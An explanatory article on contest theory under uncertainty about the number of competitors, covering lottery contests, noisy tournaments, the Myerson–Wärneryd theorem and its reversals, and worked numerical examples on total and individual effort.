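# Uncertainty about how many rivals are competing in a contest

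## What is a contest, and what does it mean not to know how many are competing?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which contestants put in effort to raise their chance of winning a prize and don't get that effort back, whether they win or lose. Examples include lobbying battles, patent races and job applications. Effort can be money, working hours or any other resource. V is what winning the prize is worth to a contestant. Contest theory is the part of game theory used to work out how much effort contestants will put in, and most of it assumes that they know how many are competing.

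Contestants often do not know how many rivals they have. A job applicant may spend a weekend writing a cover letter and preparing a work sample without knowing whether four other people are doing the same or forty. The applicant cannot recover that time if the offer doesn't come. Research competitions can involve the same uncertainty. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix launched the Netflix Prize, a public competition to improve its film recommendations. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, put the number of registered teams at about 40,000 and add that many of them were not active. A team deciding how many evenings to spend on the problem needed to know how many others were actively working on it, rather than how many had registered.

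Potential contestants are those who might compete, and active contestants are those who do. Population uncertainty means that the number of active contestants is random and that they choose their effort without knowing how many there are.

### How effort turns into winning

The standard model is the lottery contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Effort works like raffle tickets. A contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, so someone who contributes 30 out of 100 has a 30% chance. Even the contestant who exerts the most effort can lose. Theorists often generalise the model with an impact function, a rule that turns effort into weight in the draw. Tullock's version raises each contestant's effort to a power r before calculating shares. A lower r makes the outcome more random, and r = 1 gives the plain raffle.

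In an all-pay auction, the highest effort is certain to win and every bidder pays. Suppose several contestants with the same stakes all planned to spend 30 on a prize worth 100. Any one of them could spend 31 instead and win outright, so the plan is not stable, and neither is a plan to all spend any other single amount. In equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone), they randomise how much they spend.

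The labour economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published the noisy tournament model in 1981. Each contestant's output is effort plus luck, and the highest output wins. When equally able contestants all try equally hard, the luckiest one wins. A little extra effort then changes the result only if a contestant's luck nearly ties with the best luck among the rivals, so the incentive to work depends on how likely such near-ties are, which depends on how luck is distributed. If luck is uniform (every value in a range equally likely), a contestant tries just as hard against one rival as against twenty. If very large strokes of luck are common enough, adding contestants can reduce even the total effort of all contestants. Ryvkin and Drugov conclude that for every prediction about how adding competitors changes effort, some distribution of luck reverses it.

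The lottery contest is a special case of the tournament. If a tournament multiplies each contestant's effort by a random factor from a particular skewed distribution and awards the prize to the highest product, each contestant's chance of winning exactly equals their share of total effort. Results about tournaments in general therefore also apply to the lottery contest.

### When everyone knows the number

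The lottery contest with a known number of contestants takes only a few lines to solve. Assume that the n contestants are identical, that a unit of effort costs one unit of money, and that they care only about their average gain. Take one contestant who spends x while the rivals together spend Y. The expected gain is

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of effort adds V · Y/(x + Y)² to the expected prize and costs 1. The addition shrinks as x grows, so the contestant should keep spending until the two are equal:

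V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

Identical contestants face the identical problem, so look for an equilibrium in which all of them spend the same x. The rivals then spend Y = (n − 1)x and everyone together spends nx. Putting these into the condition gives V(n − 1)x/(n²x²) = 1, and solving for x gives

effort of each contestant: x = V(n − 1)/n²

total effort: nx = V(n − 1)/n.

Each contestant wins one time in n, so the average profit is V/n − V(n − 1)/n², which simplifies to V/n². A lone contestant has no rivals to outspend and takes the prize for nothing. With a prize worth 100, the numbers are these:

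| Contestants (n) | Effort of each | Total effort | Average profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

Because the prize is worth 100, the total-effort column also shows the percentage of the prize's value that the contestants use up in competing for it. Economists call this rent dissipation. The name comes from the study of rent-seeking, which is spending aimed at obtaining a favour such as a licence or a subsidy rather than at producing anything.

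In the table, total effort always rises with the number of contestants, but by smaller and smaller steps: the second contestant adds 50, the third about 17, the fourth about 8 and the fifth 5. Each contestant's effort jumps from zero to 25 when a single rival appears, then declines as more arrive. A contestant who cannot rule out being alone therefore has a hard choice, because the right effort is zero with no rivals but the highest in the table with one.

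### When the number is random

Now let the number of active contestants be a random variable, K, and let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities that K equals one, two, three and so on. Each contestant knows these probabilities and knows that they are active, but does not know the value of K.

In the binomial model, each member of a fixed pool of N potential contestants takes part independently with the same participation probability q, so the expected number of contestants is Nq. For example, if ten people each have a 0.3 probability of applying for a post, the expected number of applicants is three. *Contests with a stochastic number of players* (Lim and Matros, 2009) uses this model. The Poisson model suits cases where the pool is very large and each member is unlikely to take part, such as an online competition open to anyone. Its only parameter is the mean number of contestants, λ,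 and the probability of k contestants is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!.

A theorist need not use either, and the main results of Ryvkin and Drugov allow for much more general odds. The details of a contest can also change the odds. *The shape of luck and competition in tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, points out that organisers commonly cancel a tournament if too few people sign up. A rule like that removes the chance of being alone, and with it the zero in the table's top row.

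Most of the contest models here assume that contestants know the odds of facing each possible number of rivals, for example that three rivals are exactly twice as likely as two. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is a stronger assumption than the phrase "unknown number of rivals" suggests. *Auctions with uncertain numbers of bidders* (Levin and Ozdenoren, 2004) studies bidders who do not know these odds and judge each bid by the worst case they consider possible.

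### Being in the contest is evidence about its size

A contestant should assign higher odds to the contest being large than an outside observer would, because large contests contain more contestants than small ones. College class sizes work the same way. Most students sit in the big lectures, so the average class size that students report is larger than the average across classes.

Suppose that either one contestant or three turn up, with equal odds. In a hundred such contests, about fifty have one contestant and about fifty have three. That makes about 200 contestants, of whom about 150 are in three-person contests. The chance of a three-person contest is therefore one half for an outside observer but three quarters for someone taking part.

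The general rule is to weight each possible size k by k times its probability and divide by the mean number of contestants, μ:

probability of size k, given that one is active = k · pₖ/μ.

If there are N potential contestants, all equally likely to be active, and k of them are active, then any given one is active with probability k/N. By Bayes' rule, we multiply this by pₖ and divide by the overall chance of being active, μ/N. N cancels, which leaves kpₖ/μ. In the example the mean is 2, so three contestants get a weight of 3 × ½ ÷ 2 = ¾, which matches the headcount.

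It follows that an active contestant expects a field of μ + σ²/μ, themselves included, where σ² is the variance of K. This is more than the μ an outsider expects whenever the number of contestants is random, and the difference grows with the variance.

The larger figure includes the contestant, so the expected number of rivals is one lower. In the binomial case with ten potential applicants and a participation probability of 0.3, an outsider expects 3 applicants, while an active applicant expects 3.7, of whom 2.7 are rivals. Because people decide independently in this case, one applicant's participation gives no information about whether the other nine will apply. In the Poisson case, as Lauermann and Speit (2023) explain in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, a bidder's belief about the number of other bidders is the same as an outsider's belief about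 the total number, so if the outsider expects five bidders, a bidder expects five others.

When something draws contestants in together, a contestant's own entry is evidence about how many others entered. Suppose a boom brings nine contestants and a slump brings one, with equal odds. An outsider expects five contestants. But nine in every ten entrants entered during a boom, so a contestant who cannot tell boom from slump expects 7.2 rivals. This weighting applies only to contestants who might have stayed out, because one who would have entered regardless learns nothing from having entered.

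### Comparisons that are easily confused

The question "Does uncertainty about the number of contestants lower effort?" has more than one meaning, so two people can answer it differently without disagreeing. The example with one or three contestants and a prize worth 100 shows how the meanings differ. Total effort below is an average over the possible numbers of contestants.

Variation in the number of contestants can reduce total effort even when the contestants know how many are competing. In the table, two contestants spend a total of 50. If instead one or three take part with equal probability, and they can see how many there are, total effort is zero half the time and 66.7 the other half, an average of 33.3. The mean number of contestants is still two, but average total effort is a third lower, because going from two contestants to one reduces effort by more than going from two to three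 increases it. Myerson and Wärneryd (2006) proved in *Population uncertainty in contests* that total effort is lower with an uncertain number of contestants than with a certain number of the same mean, provided that at least one contestant is sure to take part.

A contest organiser usually cannot control the random number of contestants, only whether to disclose or conceal the actual number before the active contestants choose their effort. Although uncertainty lowers effort, disclosing the number does not necessarily raise it. In the plain lottery contest, average total effort is 33.3 under both disclosure and concealment. Under concealment, each contestant exerts the average of the table's entries weighted by a participant's odds, which is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 22.2, or 16.7, and there are two contestants on average.

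If three contestants turn up three times in four instead of half the time, the expected number rises from 2 to 2.5, and average total effort rises from 33.3 to 50. That is still only as much as two contestants produce when there are certain to be two.

A change that increases the number of contestants can still lead each active contestant to expect fewer rivals. Suppose that either nobody turns up or three people do. Anyone who is active then knows that there are three. Now replace the empty contests with contests of one. The number of contestants has gone up or stayed the same in every case, but an active contestant now has a one-in-four chance of being alone, and so spends 16.7 instead of 22.2. Ryvkin and Drugov give a condition that rules out such reversals. Binomial and Poisson numbers satisfy it, which is one reason theorists like them.

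Different properties of a contest settle these questions, which is a further sign that they are separate. Evidence on one comparison therefore cannot stand in for evidence on another. Ryvkin and Drugov's 2019 version has a separate proposition on each comparison for the noisy tournament. Whether a higher number of contestants raises total effort depends on how steeply the cost of effort climbs and on the failure rate of luck (roughly, how likely luck is to be at a given level, given that it is at least that high). The comparison between a random number and a fixed one depends on the curvature of the logarithm of luck's probability density. The effect of disclosing the number depends on whether the cost of one more unit of effort rises at an increasing or a decreasing rate, and hardly at all on the distribution of luck.

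### Where the question came from

Auction theorists studied this uncertainty before contest theorists did. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so a bidder wants to know whether anyone else is bidding. McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Auctions with a stochastic number of bidders*, and Steven Matthews in the same year, analysed what happens when bidders do not know. According to Kong (2019), *Not Knowing the Competition*, they showed that concealing the number raises the seller's expected revenue if bidders dislike risk and do not dislike it more as they get richer. If bidders are indifferent to risk, the seller's expected revenue is the same either way. When the number is concealed, their bids are, as Lauermann and Speit put it, a weighted average of what they would have bid at each known number. The plain lottery contest has the same averaging property.

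That neutrality is easily lost. Lauermann and Speit studied auctions in which the object is worth the same to everyone but nobody is sure how much. Winning such an auction is usually bad news, because it suggests that the other bidders had less promising information about the object's value. But if the number of bidders is unknown, winning with a low bid may only mean that hardly anyone else bid, which is no reason to think the object is worth less. The textbook result that bidders with more promising information always bid more therefore no longer holds, and when the expected number of bidders is large, many bidders with different information make the same bid.

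In some real auctions, bidders do not know how many rivals they have. Kong studied oil and gas lease auctions held by the state of New Mexico between 2005 and 2014, some by sealed bid and some by open outcry. In the open auctions, a lone bidder paid exactly the reserve price, the published minimum of roughly $15.63 an acre. In the sealed-bid auctions, lone bidders offered several times the reserve, which they would not have done if they had known they were alone. Sealed bidding also raised about 30 percent more revenue on comparable leases, and Kong estimates that most of the difference arose because bidders disliked risk and did not know how many others had entered.

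But auction results do not automatically carry over to contests. A losing bidder in a New Mexico lease sale keeps their money, whereas a losing contestant has already spent it, so overestimating the competition costs a contestant something even when they lose.

The game theorist Roger Myerson developed a more general theory in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games* (Myerson, 1998), showing how to analyse any game in which the set of players is random. He also identified the properties that distinguish the Poisson case. One of these, which he called environmental equivalence, is that players and outsiders hold the same beliefs about who else is in the game. His worked example was a large election, where no voter can know how many others will vote.

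Myerson and Karl Wärneryd applied the idea to contests in 2006. They were trying to explain why measured spending on rent-seeking is far below what the standard models predict. Uncertainty about the number of rivals could be part of the reason. Work on the binomial case began the same year. In *A note on Poisson contests*, Kahana and Klunover later used environmental equivalence to obtain a similar result when the number of contestants is Poisson with a mean of at least two. These papers studied only the lottery contest and its close relatives. Ryvkin and Drugov were the first to analyze the noisy tournament with a random number of contestants and a general distribution of luck.

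## When does uncertainty about the number lower total effort, and when does it raise it?

Myerson and Wärneryd proved that in lottery contests where at least one contestant is sure to take part, total effort is lower when the number of contestants is random than when it is fixed at the same mean. This holds whatever the probability of each possible number.

For the plain lottery contest the proof is short, and it also shows where the result stops holding.

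### The proof for the lottery contest

Suppose every other active contestant spends x\*, and one contestant is deciding how much to spend. If k contestants are active and this one spends x, their chance of winning is x/(x + (k − 1)x\*). Starting from x = x\*, one more unit of effort adds V(k − 1)/(k²x\*) to the expected prize. The contestant does not know k, but gives each size the participant's weight kpₖ/μ. In equilibrium the average gain from one more unit must equal its cost:

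Σ (kpₖ/μ) · V(k − 1)/(k²x\*) = 1.

Solve this for x\* and multiply by the expected number of contestants, μ. The result is

total effort = V · Σ pₖ(1 − 1/k), summed over k ≥ 1.

Each unit of effort raises the chance of winning by less than the unit before, so no contestant can do better by choosing a different amount.

V(1 − 1/k) is what k contestants spend between them when they know there are k. Total effort under uncertainty is therefore just the average of the known-number totals. If at least one contestant is sure to take part, the probabilities from one upwards add to 1, and the formula becomes

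total effort = V(1 − E[1/K]),

where E stands for the average over the possible numbers. With exactly μ contestants for certain, the total would be V(1 − 1/μ). Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

shortfall = (V/μ²) · E[(K − μ)²/K].

A square is never negative, so the shortfall is positive unless K always equals μ. That proves the theorem for this contest.

The formula also shows what makes the shortfall large. Because each squared deviation is divided by K, a contest with two contestants too few loses more effort than a contest with two too many gains. Here are some cases for a prize worth 100, where "or" means equal odds:

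| Number of contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain | 22.2 | 66.7 | |
| 2 or 4 | 20.8 | 62.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 or 5 | 13.3 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 30 for certain | 3.22 | 96.7 | |
| 20 or 40 | 3.21 | 96.3 | 0.4 |

Uncertainty between 20 and 40 contestants is as large, relative to the mean, as uncertainty between two and four, but the shortfall in total effort is a tenth of the size. With either 20 or 30 contestants, total effort is worth nearly as much as the prize. In the lottery contest, then, uncertainty about the number matters mainly when the contest might be very small, and most of all when a contestant might be alone.

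When the mean number of contestants, μ, is not a whole number, no real contest can have exactly μ contestants. For a mean of 2.5, the formula gives a total effort of 60, but the least uncertain real contest with that mean, which is equally likely to have two or three contestants, produces 58.3.

### If nobody might turn up

Uncertainty can raise total effort when the condition that at least one contestant is sure to take part doesn't hold. Suppose that either nobody or two people take part, with equal odds. Anyone who takes part knows that there are two contestants, so each spends 25. Total effort is 50 half the time and zero the other half, an average of 25. The mean number of contestants is one, and if there were always exactly one, total effort would be zero.

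This happens because effort cannot be negative. The curve V(1 − 1/k) is zero at one contestant and falls without limit as k approaches zero, but total effort in an empty contest is zero, the same as with one contestant. Moving probability from one contestant to none therefore doesn't change expected total effort, while moving the same amount from one to two adds 50 whenever two contestants take part.

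In the plain lottery contest, this exception arises only when the mean number of contestants, μ, is below two. The curve V(1 − 1/k) bends downwards, so its tangent at k = μ lies on or above it at every size from one upwards. At k = 0 the height of the tangent is V(1 − 2/μ), which is zero or more exactly when μ is at least two. The tangent is then on or above the true total at every possible size, including zero, so the average total cannot exceed V(1 − 1/μ) and the theorem holds even if there might be no contestants. For every mean below two, a contest with either zero or two contestants is a counterexample, because its average total effort is Vμ/4, which is higher than V(1 − 1/μ) by V(2 − μ)²/(4μ).

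Two is also the threshold in the published version of the theorem for Poisson numbers, which always leave some chance of an empty contest. Compared with a known number of contestants equal to the mean, uncertainty lowers total effort from 50 to 36.6 when the mean is two, and from 66.7 to 53.9 when it is three. With a mean of one, uncertainty raises it from zero to 14.7. For Poisson numbers in the plain lottery contest, the switch comes at a mean of about 1.26, but two is a safe threshold because it works for all distributions.

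### Groups of unknown size

Sometimes contestants know how many sides there are but not how many people are on each, as when two industry associations lobby against each other and neither knows how many active members the other has. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Contests between groups of unknown size*, found that this uncertainty also lowers total effort. If the odds of each possible size are the same for every group, the groups invest less in total than they would if everyone knew each group had the average size. For two groups, a similar result holds even when those odds differ between them.

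The size of the drop depends on the groups' relative strength. In a simple case, two groups compete for a prize worth 100 to each member of the winning group, and a group's chance of winning is its share of all the effort. Nobody knows the size of either group, including their own. If s is the first group's share of all the people involved, solving for equilibrium as before gives a total effort of 50 − 200 × Var(s), where Var is the variance. When each group has one or three members, independently and with equal odds, the total is 43.75. When the two groups are always the same size, s is always one half, so the total is 50 however uncertain that common size is.

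The working-paper version, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2017), allowed any correlation between the group sizes and covered shocks that affect all the groups together, such as a boom that brings new members to each group. A larger shock usually weakens the effect of uncertainty, except when it strongly magnifies the differences between groups. If the boom adds ten members to each group in the example, the sizes become eleven or thirteen, the shares barely vary, and total effort is 49.8.

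### Luck that reverses the theorem

All these results concern lottery contests, which assume one particular kind of luck. In 2019, Ryvkin and Drugov studied other kinds using the noisy tournament, assuming that at least two contestants always take part. Between two such tournaments with the same expected number of contestants, the one with the more spread-out number has lower total effort if the density of luck is log-concave and higher total effort if it is log-convex.

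The density of luck is the curve showing how likely each level of luck is. It is log-concave if its logarithm bends downwards and log-convex if its logarithm bends upwards. An easier test is to move along the curve towards better luck in equal steps and see what percentage of its height it loses at each step. The bell-shaped normal distribution loses 39%, 78% and 92% in the first three steps of one standard deviation from the middle. These losses grow, so the distribution is log-concave, and extreme luck soon becomes almost impossible. Pareto distributions, which economists use for the sizes of fortunes and cities, are log-convex. For example, the Pareto density 1/(1 + x)², which starts at x = 0, loses 75%, 56% and 44% in its first three steps of one unit. These losses shrink, so enormous luck stays possible. The exponential distribution loses the same percentage at every step, so it is both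 log-concave and log-convex.

Neither half of the result covers the lognormal distribution. It has a hump in the middle, which a log-convex curve cannot have, and a heavy tail (very large values are fairly common), which a log-concave curve cannot have.

Why should the curvature of a logarithm decide the matter? Let the prize be worth 1 and let effort e cost e²/2. Ryvkin and Drugov's working paper makes use of a function m(z), the density of luck at the level that a share z of all draws fall below. With k ≥ 2 contestants, total effort in equilibrium is k(k − 1) times the integral of zᵏ⁻²m(z) from 0 to 1. Integrating by parts twice (and assuming that m and its slope are finite at z = 1) turns this into

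total effort with k contestants = k·m(1) − m′(1) + ∫ zᵏ m″(z) dz.

The first two terms sum to a linear function of k, so spreading k around its mean does not change the sum's average. Uncertainty can therefore affect total effort only through the integral. For any z between 0 and 1, zᵏ is convex in k, so spreading k out raises the average of zᵏ. Whether that raises or lowers total effort depends on the sign of m″. The slope of m equals the slope of the log density, so m″ is negative when the density is log-concave and positive when it is log-convex.

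The lottery contest corresponds to m(z) = −z ln z, and putting this into the formula gives a total effort of 1 − 1/k, as before. If luck is uniformly or exponentially distributed, m″ is zero, so uncertainty doesn't change total effort as long as there are always at least two contestants.

A cost function other than e²/2 would change the totals, but not which tournament has the higher one. Both tournaments have the same expected number of contestants, so total effort is higher in the one that gives each contestant the stronger incentive.

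### A Pareto example

For the Pareto density 1/(1 + x)², the chance that luck exceeds x is 1/(1 + x). The tail index is 1, so doubling a large x roughly halves the chance of exceeding it. Average luck is infinite, but this causes no problem here because only the ranking of outputs matters.

The formula gives a total effort of 2/(k + 1), which can also be derived more intuitively. Ryvkin and Drugov show that total effort with a cost of e²/2 equals the average failure rate of luck at the second-highest draw, because a contestant wins by getting past that draw. In this Pareto case, the failure rate at x is 1/(1 + x), which is also the chance of exceeding x. If each of the k draws is placed on a scale from 0 to 1 by the share of the distribution below it, the draws divide the scale, on average, into k + 1 equal pieces. Two of those pieces lie above the second-highest draw, so the average chance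 of exceeding it, and therefore total effort, is 2/(k + 1).

Total effort falls as contestants are added, from 0.667 with two to 0.5 with three and 0.4 with four. Each added contestant tends to push the best draws further into the tail, where they lie far apart, so a little extra effort rarely changes who wins.

Total effort falls more between two and three contestants than between three and four, so uncertainty about the number raises it. If two and four contestants are equally likely, average total effort is (0.667 + 0.4)/2 = 0.533, about 7% more than the 0.5 when there are certain to be three. In the lottery contest, the same uncertainty lowered total effort by about 6%.

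Effort is no longer measured in money, so these figures are not shares of the prize. The total cost of effort is 4.2% of the prize when there are certain to be three contestants and 4.7% when there could be either two or four. Contestants put in little effort in either case because luck decides nearly everything.

Such calculations find an effort level that a contestant can't improve on with a small change. A big change, such as giving up, might still be better, and in noisy tournaments this is a serious possibility. Ryvkin and Drugov's published paper gives conditions that are sufficient to exclude it. In this example, the conditions require marginal cost to rise by more than 4 per unit of effort when there are certain to be three contestants, and by more than 6.33 when there may be two or four. A cost of 3.5e², whose marginal cost rises by 7 per unit, satisfies both. Using this cost divides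 all the efforts by seven and leaves the 7% increase unchanged.

The paper notes that these conditions are stricter than necessary. With the original cost of e²/2, marginal cost rises by 1 per unit of effort, while the marginal gain in the chance of winning never rises by as much as one half per unit in either version of the example. Each contestant's expected profit therefore has a single peak, and the equilibrium exists.

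### What the reversal depends on

This example depends on there always being at least two contestants. A lone contestant makes no effort under any kind of luck, so total effort at k = 1 is zero, not the 1 given by the formula 2/(k + 1). If the number of contestants is one or five with equal odds, average total effort in the Pareto tournament is 0.167, a third of what three for certain would produce. Even a small chance of being alone can cancel the gain from uncertainty. If the number is two or four with probability 10/11 and one or five with probability 1/11, with equal odds within each pair, the chance of a lone contestant is only about 4.5%, but average total effort falls back to 0.5, the same as with three for certain.

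When luck is log-concave, by contrast, one sure contestant is enough for uncertainty to lower total effort. Effort is zero at k = 1, which makes the drop from two contestants to one steeper and strengthens the result. The theorem of Myerson and Wärneryd therefore needs a weaker guarantee about attendance than its reversal does. A rule that cancels contests with fewer than two entrants guarantees at least two contestants, but job applicants and lobbyists often have no such rule to rely on.

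It also matters whether luck is added to effort or multiplies it, because a heavy tail alone does not produce Ryvkin and Drugov's reversal. They argue that the reversal is relevant in practice, citing findings of heavy tails in the value of inventions and in book sales. In the tournament version of the plain lottery contest, the random factors that multiply effort also have a heavy tail, with an index of 1, yet uncertainty lowers total effort. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, but it also gives the luck term a much lighter tail. If luck with an exact Pareto distribution multiplies effort, its logarithm is exponential, which is the borderline case where uncertainty has no effect.

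To apply the reversal to a research competition, one therefore needs to know whether a breakthrough is as likely, and as large, for a team that made little effort as for one that worked hard. Knowing that a few inventions are worth vastly more than the rest is not enough. If hard work multiplies the value of a lucky idea, the Pareto example is the wrong model.

There is very little direct evidence. Ryvkin and Drugov found virtually no empirical research on how the shape of luck affects behaviour in tournaments. The one exception they knew of was an experiment by List and colleagues, which compared luck with rising, flat and falling densities. Total effort rose with the number of contestants in all three cases, as theory predicts for luck with light tails and rising failure rates. The experiment supports the general approach but did not test heavy tails, which are necessary for the reversal.

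### Can this explain why lobbyists spend so little?

Myerson and Wärneryd offered their theorem as a possible explanation for low spending on rent-seeking, which economists call the Tullock paradox. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) lists uncertainty about the number of contestants among the proposed explanations, along with dislike of risk, differences in how much contestants value the prize, and lobbying in groups.

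In a lottery contest, total spending is zero with fewer than two contestants, and at least half the prize but never all of it with two or more. Average spending, as a share of the prize, therefore lies between half the probability of having two or more contestants and that probability itself. If lobbyists spend 5% of the prize on average, uncertainty could explain this only if two or more of them compete in just 5% to 10% of contests.

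Ordinary uncertainty does not come close to meeting that requirement. When the number of contestants is Poisson with a mean of three, they still spend 54% of the prize's value. Getting down to 1% with the same mean would require something like a single lobbyist 99 times in 100 and a crowd of 201 the remaining time. The Tullock paradox concerns spending that is tiny compared with the prize, and in this model such spending means that most lobbyists have no opponent. That may be true of many obscure tax provisions, but then the low spending is mostly due to the lack of competition.

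A further difficulty is that disclosing the number leaves average total effort in the plain lottery contest unchanged, so average spending would be just as low if every lobbyist knew how many rivals they had. Not knowing the number changes only who spends and when. Suppose a lobbyist is alone in 98 contests out of 100 and has one rival in the other two, with a prize worth 100. Lobbyists who can't see whether they have a rival spend about 1 every time. Those who can see spend nothing in the 98 contests and 25 each in the other two. The average total is 1 in both cases. Spending records could in principle distinguish steady small sums from rare large ones, but the low average behind the paradox is consistent with both.

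Dickson and colleagues offer a different explanation, for contests in which the contestants divide the prize in proportion to their effort. They assume that each extra unit of the prize is worth less to a contestant than the one before. With n contestants, a prize of size Z and effort that costs its own value in money, the share of the prize used up is

((n − 1)/n) · v′(Z/n),

where v′ is the value of one more unit to someone who already has their share. If the value of a share is proportional to its square root, a prize a hundred times larger lowers this fraction to a tenth. Their model predicts low spending on large prizes and, if values fall off steeply enough, spending above the value of the prize on small ones. That would fit both the lobbying data and laboratory contests, where stakes are small and people routinely spend more than theory predicts. Uncertainty about the number can account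 only for the low spending. On the other hand, diminishing value is a natural assumption for a person and a less natural one for a large company seeking a subsidy, to which the hundredth million may be worth about as much as the first.

### Using up the whole prize, or more

Total effort can be high when contestants don't know how many rivals they face, even if everyone behaves as the theory assumes. Kahana and Klunover (2016), in *Complete rent dissipation when the number of rent seekers is uncertain*, showed that contestants in a Tullock contest with a random number of participants can, on average, spend the full value of the prize between them without randomising their effort.

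Increasing returns to effort, meaning a Tullock power r above 1, make this possible. Total effort is then r times its level in the plain contest. When two and four contestants are equally likely, total effort in the plain contest is 62.5% of the prize, so r = 1.6 raises it to 100%. Each contestant then expects to break even, and would expect a loss from spending more or less. With three contestants for certain and the same r, the formula puts total effort at about 107% of the prize. Contestants would not accept the expected loss, so no equilibrium of this kind exists to compare with the uncertain case. To infer low spending from hidden rivals, one therefore also has to show that returns to effort are not increasing.

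Spending can exceed the prize if contestants care about doing better than each other. In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) studied which effort levels would survive in a small population where success is relative. An effort level is evolutionarily stable if a single contestant who departs from it cannot end up ahead of the others. In their model, if each of n potential contestants takes part independently with the same probability, stable effort is n/(n − 1) times ordinary equilibrium effort, whatever that probability is.

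The factor is n/(n − 1) because every percentage point that one contestant adds to their chance of winning comes out of the others' chances. The n − 1 others each lose an average of 1/(n − 1) of a point, so a contestant who cares about the gap between themselves and the average rival gains 1 + 1/(n − 1) = n/(n − 1) points. With five potential contestants, the factor is 1.25. If each takes part with probability one half, total effort rises from 50.7 to 63.3 for a prize of 100.

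If chance determines who takes part, then even with the extra effort, average spending exceeds the value of the prize only when returns to effort are increasing and the probability of taking part is high enough. If contestants instead choose whether to enter for a fixed fee, they enter more often than ordinary profit-seekers would, and the fees add to total spending. With three potential contestants, diminishing returns (r = 0.75) and a prize of 100, average spending including fees exceeds the prize for any fee between about 8.3 and 60.7. Contestants who cared only about their own profit would never spend more than the prize on average, because they could stay out.

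Spite is one reason to behave like this, but self-interest can lead to the same effort when the losers pay for the winner's prize. Gu and colleagues give the example of welfare policies funded by taxing those who lose the political contest. Many lobbying contests work this way, which makes the low spending in the Tullock paradox harder to explain.

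## How does one contestant's effort change with the chance of meeting rivals?

When rivals become more likely to take part in a lottery contest, total effort rises, but each contestant's effort may rise or fall. We can see why in the binomial model, where each of n potential contestants is active with probability q, so an active contestant has between zero and n − 1 rivals.

If a contestant knew they had j rivals, they would spend Vj/(j + 1)². Because they don't know j, they spend the average of these amounts, weighted by the chance of each j:

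effort of each = V · Σ C(n − 1, j) · qʲ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ · j/(j + 1)², summed over j from 0 to n − 1.

C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to pick j rivals out of n − 1, and the powers of q and 1 − q give the chance that exactly those rivals turn up. Lim and Matros proved that this is the only equilibrium in which all active contestants spend the same amount, without randomizing.

### Why effort rises and then falls

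Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, used a contest with six potential contestants and a prize of 120. A contestant who knew the number of rivals would spend 0 with no rivals, 30 with one, 26.7 with two, 22.5 with three, 19.2 with four and 16.7 with five. Averaging these for different values of q gives:

| Participation probability (q) | Chance of having no rivals | Effort of each | Total effort |
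|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.232 | 27% | 20.5 | 28.5 |
| 0.43 | 6% | 23.9 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 23.6 | 70.7 |
| 0.771 | under 0.1% | 19.9 | 92.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 |

Lim and Matros showed that this pattern holds for any number of potential contestants above two. As q increases, individual effort rises to a single peak and then falls, while total effort always rises. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2016), in *Contests with group size uncertainty*, found considerable support for the theory in the laboratory.

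Adding one rival raises a contestant's right effort from 0 to 30 if none of the other four potential rivals takes part, but lowers it by between 2.5 and 4.2 if at least one does. This is because the first rival gives the contestant a reason to try, while each further rival reduces the chance of winning. The rise is much larger than any of the falls, so effort keeps increasing with q until the chance that the other four are all absent is down to about 11%, which happens when q is about 0.43.

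With only two potential contestants, there are no further rivals to dilute a contestant's effort, which is Vq/4 and rises all the way to q = 1. With three, effort peaks at q = 0.9, where a contestant expects 1.8 rivals. The expected number of rivals at the peak is 2.1 with six potential contestants and about 2.3 in a very large pool. So in pools of three or more, contestants who don't know how many rivals they face try hardest when they expect about two, whereas those who do know try hardest against exactly one, because someone who expects one rival on average still has a fair chance of facing none.

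Total effort keeps rising because the extra contestants more than make up for the drop in each one's effort. Between q = 0.5 and q = 1, the average number of contestants doubles, while each one's effort falls by 29%.

A contestant's effort is therefore a poor guide to how many rivals they expect. Contestants spend about 20 when q is 0.232 and they expect 1.2 rivals, and also when q is 0.771 and they expect 3.9.

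The rising part of the curve comes entirely from the chance of being alone. Ryvkin and Drugov note that if the number of contestants is binomial but can never be zero or one, effort only falls as q rises. In the example, it would fall from almost 30 at very low values of q to 16.7 at q = 1. An organiser could achieve this by cancelling contests with fewer than two entrants, but only before the entrants spend anything. If a lone entrant learns of the cancellation after spending and gets no refund, the efforts in the table don't change, because extra effort doesn't help a lone entrant whether or not the contest is cancelled.

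Whether effort eventually falls as q rises depends on how luck is distributed. In a noisy tournament with uniform luck, one rival has the same effect on effort as twenty, so a higher q affects effort only by making it more likely that there is at least one rival, and effort always rises with q.

Ryvkin and Drugov also give an example in which adding a second and third rival raises effort. Luck follows a lopsided bell curve, so bad luck can be far more extreme than good luck. With a prize of 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, individual effort rises from 0.0625 with two contestants to 0.0741 with three and 0.0750 with four, then falls to 0.0727 with five. They also prove that, when the number of contestants is binomial or Poisson, effort has at most one peak if the density of luck has a single peak, but effort's peak can come much later than in the lottery contest.

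### When more contestants turn up than anyone planned for

In the plain lottery contest, contestants' total spending can exceed the prize only when they don't know how many are competing. If each of six potential contestants enters with probability q = 0.5, those who enter spend 23.6 each, however many rivals they turn out to have. All six enter in one contest out of 64 on average, and together they then spend 141 on a prize of 120.

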